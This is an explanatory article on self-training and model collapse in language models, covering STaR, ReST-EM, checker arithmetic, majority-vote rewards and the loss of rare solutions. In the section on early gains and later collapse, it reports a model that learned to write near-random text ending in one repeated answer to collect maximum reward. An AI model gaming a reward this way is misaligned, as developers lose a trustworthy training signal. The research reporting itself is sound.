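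The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the whole previous dataset and the team added a fixed amount of new real text, so the real share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This setup is harsher than accumulation because the rewriting replaces the older real text. With the truncated loss, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance fell below a set level.

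The truncated loss delays collapse, and the delay depends on the threshold. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also simulated a bell curve with sampling that favoured likely values, which shrank the variance every generation. A threshold of 0.85 slowed the shrinkage considerably, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The truncated loss offsets one bias with another, so a developer has to match the threshold to how strongly the sampling favours likely text. It also adds no new information, so it cannot restore rare material that has disappeared from the data.

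## Self-training with a checker, and without one

Real data limits drift because it brings in information from outside the model. A checker can also bring in outside information, without supplying any text. In the usual loop, the model generates answers, SFT trains it on the ones that pass a check, and the resulting model generates the next batch.

### STaR and ReST-EM

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. In each round they fine-tuned the original model instead of the latest one, to limit overfitting.

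Problems the model fails add no training data, so this loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. For those problems, the team put the correct answer in the prompt, had the model write reasoning towards it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training. GPT-J reached 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

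The check covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. On these five-option questions, a random guess passes one time in five. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a version called ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH training problems, and they kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The largest model gained 6.3 points on MATH, mostly in the first round. It scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so the later rounds helped slightly more than extra data did.

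When the model was trained on APPS, a set of programming problems, the second round made it worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and the team suspects overfitting because APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems. Scores on 23 other reasoning tasks showed no major loss, whereas the smaller models in the Princeton runs showed forgetting.

### The arithmetic of a checker

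Suppose a share $a$ of the model's answers is right, and the checker accepts a share $\phi$ of right answers and $\psi$ of wrong ones. The share of kept answers that is right is

$$a' = \frac{a\phi}{a\phi + (1-a)\psi}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by $\phi/\psi$. If 60% of answers are right and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 0.57/0.65 ≈ 88% of the kept answers are right. If the next model reproduces what it trained on, a second round of filtering raises the share to 97%. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the share unchanged, however strict it is.

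The 97% assumes that wrong answers slip through at random. A real checker tends to miss the same errors every time. Suppose 8% of the model's answers contain an error that always passes, and the other 32% contain errors that never do. The checker still accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start, but later rounds go differently:

| Rounds of filtering | Right answers kept, if errors pass at random | Right answers kept, if the same errors always pass |
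|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% |

In the last column, the undetected error passes slightly more often than a right answer, so it becomes more common relative to right answers from the second round on and overtakes them at about the 40th round.

### Verification in experiments

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a related result for a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. The classifier learns whichever label is in the majority among the kept examples, so it ends up either perfect or always wrong. It succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

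$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

which is the rate at which kept right and wrong labels are equally common. With no checker the limit is 50%, and with the checker above it is 83%. A checker can therefore be far from perfect and still be useful.

One experiment used a small transformer that predicted the eigenvalues of matrices. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, but the model could not reliably pick it out: the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions did worse than the original model, while filtering the predictions with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. A checker that kept every right answer and about half of the wrong ones was enough to match the original model.

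A stronger model is not always a better checker. In a news-summarisation experiment, Feng and colleagues generated summaries with Llama 2 and compared ways of choosing which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting by its probabilities worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable under Llama 2's own probabilities worked better and produced a model that outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues point out that the process also used news articles the generator had not trained on, so the improvement did not come from Llama 2's selection alone.

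The code models that declined over five rounds of unfiltered training also declined with filters. Song and colleagues compared a test of whether each program compiled with a score from the model itself, based on whether it favoured the word "good" or "bad" for the program. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which started at 37.2% on HumanEval+ and 58.2% on MBPP+, the results after five rounds were:

| Filter | Kept programs that ran | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
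|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Must compile | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model's own score | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Compiling is a weak test of correctness, since a program can run and still give the wrong result. Using the model's own score instead gave better HumanEval+ results for three of the four models, but the scorer then changes along with the generator. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while its benchmark results fell. Song and colleagues prove that once a model gives everything it writes the same score, filtering has no effect.

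### Selection as preference training

A filter also trains the model on whatever else affects acceptance. If a fixed filter accepts answer $y$ with probability $r(y)$, and each model reproduces its training data exactly, then after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, r(y)^t = \pi_0(y)\, e^{t \log r(y)}$$

This is the best model under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is $\log r(y)$ and the penalty weight is $1/t$. Each extra round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) states the general conclusion.

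Small preferences in which answers people keep compound over rounds of self-training, even if nobody intends them to. If people keep every long answer and 90% of equally correct short ones in each round, the ratio of long to short answers grows by a factor of 2.9 in ten rounds and 8.2 in twenty.

### Majority voting in place of a checker

Without known answers, a developer can sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. That answer is usually more accurate than a single sample, but training on it can only reinforce what the model already answers most often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward is agreement with the majority and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the majority answer never changes and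 every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving only that answer.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers 15% of the time. The table compares ideal updates at $\beta = 1$ with the checker above, assuming that it passes wrong answers at random.

| Rounds | Right answers with the checker | Right answers with majority voting |
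|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 94% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% |

In a related test, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence instead of voting. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right for only three problems. For the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong.

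### Early gains and later collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting. For each question, the model wrote 32 answers, and those that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it did as well as RL with rewards based on the true answers.

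On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement among the model's answers jumped at the same time, as did its KL divergence from the original model. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward.

Later experiments showed the same pattern. He et al. varied the settings of five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly all the runs eventually declined. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting remained stable over long training in only one case, a model specialised in mathematics. But the damage can be narrow. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained by majority vote collapsed in mathematics but scored about the same as before on programming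 and general knowledge.

The model improves early in training even though many of the majority answers it trains on are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this happens because each update combines hundreds of questions, and errors on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. They also corrupted the true labels and measured how well the resulting update aligned with the correct one, where 1 is perfect alignment. Alignment stayed at 1 within error when they flipped 20% of labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length.

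Training by majority vote on some questions could correct the model's answers to others. Of 66 hard held-out problems whose majority answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps. Training with true answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on held-out problems from 74.7% to 84.5% over the same 20 steps, compared with 77.2% for voting.

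Errors stop cancelling when they share a direction, and a habit of giving the same answer everywhere is one such direction. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models this with $N$ problems that each have two possible answers. If $z_i$ is the log-odds between the answers to problem $i$, then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \bar{F}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the average push from the vote towards the leading answer, $\bar F$ is the mean of that push over all problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly shared weights move every answer the same way. The term with $1/N$ settles each problem on its own majority answer, and does so more slowly as the number of problems $N$ grows, while the shared term does not slow down.

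If different problems favour different answers, $\bar F$ starts near zero, but a small random imbalance grows while most problems are undecided. With three votes per problem, "undecided" means a probability between 21% and 79%. A larger training set leaves problems undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. This fits the results of He and colleagues, whose runs were stable with 128 or fewer problems and failed with 512 or more. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back.

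### Catching confident errors

Agreement also rises when a model improves, so a rise alone is not a warning. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, it rose almost as fast with training on true answers as with voting. However, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with voting, while it stayed at 9 or 10 with true answers. A developer therefore needs some problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, which was enough to stop training near the peak.

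They also prevented collapse by taking the majority answers from the original model once and keeping them fixed. These labels were no more accurate, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing them. Final performance was similar to the peak with updated votes. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed collapse, and they could identify those problems without true answers by how strongly the original model's votes agreed. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels provided much less of the correct update than current votes did.

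### How a perfect checker can still lose solutions

A reliable checker prevents confident errors, but it cannot preserve a correct solution that the model never samples. Suppose 5% of a model's correct answers to a problem use an unusual method. If the training set includes ten correct answers, there is about a 60% chance that none of them uses it. The method can then fade over later rounds, as rare words do in recursive training without a filter. Restarting from the original weights, as STaR does, does not return the method to the data, because the latest model generates the answers.

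The filter also drops hard problems that the model fails on every attempt. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 40% to 80% but lowers the rate on a hard one from 1% to 0.2%. Average pass@1 rises from 20.5% to 40.1%, while average pass@64 falls from 74% to 56%.

Three 2026 papers measured both scores. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* covers logic puzzles and mathematics, and *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* covers chemical reactions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks RL with true answers, so errors in the reward cannot explain its result.

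| Task and training | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, three rounds of self-training | 31.0% → 44.1% | 78.0% → 78.8% (k = 32) |
| MATH problems, three rounds of self-training | 75.8% → 78.3% | 93.8% → 94.0% (k = 32) |
| Chemistry, self-training | 28.7% → 41.6% | 63.8% → 67.9% (k = 9) |
| Mathematics, RL from pass 5 to pass 20 over the data | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (k = 256) |

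Self-training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. In the chemistry experiment, a vote over nine answers from the original model was right 46.1% of the time, more often than a single answer from the self-trained model. Only the RL run shows a clear loss, which was not visible in pass@1.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested self-training with an exact checker on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model wrote short programs to transform text, and an interpreter tested them on examples the model had not seen. In all four runs, the trained model was ahead at pass@8, but the original model overtook it at pass@64. The original could therefore still solve some problems that the trained model had become very unlikely to solve.

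Models seem to need outside information to gain new abilities. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared self-training with learning from an external teacher on problems the original model rarely solved. Self-training brought at most 2 of these problems within reach per run, while learning from the teacher brought 8 to 11 within reach.

Narrowing is not inevitable. ReST-EM raised pass@k at every $k$ that Singh and colleagues tested, with the largest gains at pass@1. Strozzi also cites an experiment called ProRL, in which a model trained through long RL runs with a KL penalty and varied tasks solved problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

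Some of the narrowing comes from settings that a developer can change. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model's entropy fell by 60% in four rounds when it trained on its own unfiltered answers, with two passes over each batch and the least likely tokens removed from sampling. With one pass per round and no truncation, entropy stayed flat. Even with those settings, a checker would discard hard problems with no correct sample, so a developer who uses a checker also needs to sample more attempts on those problems or reuse correct answers from earlier rounds.
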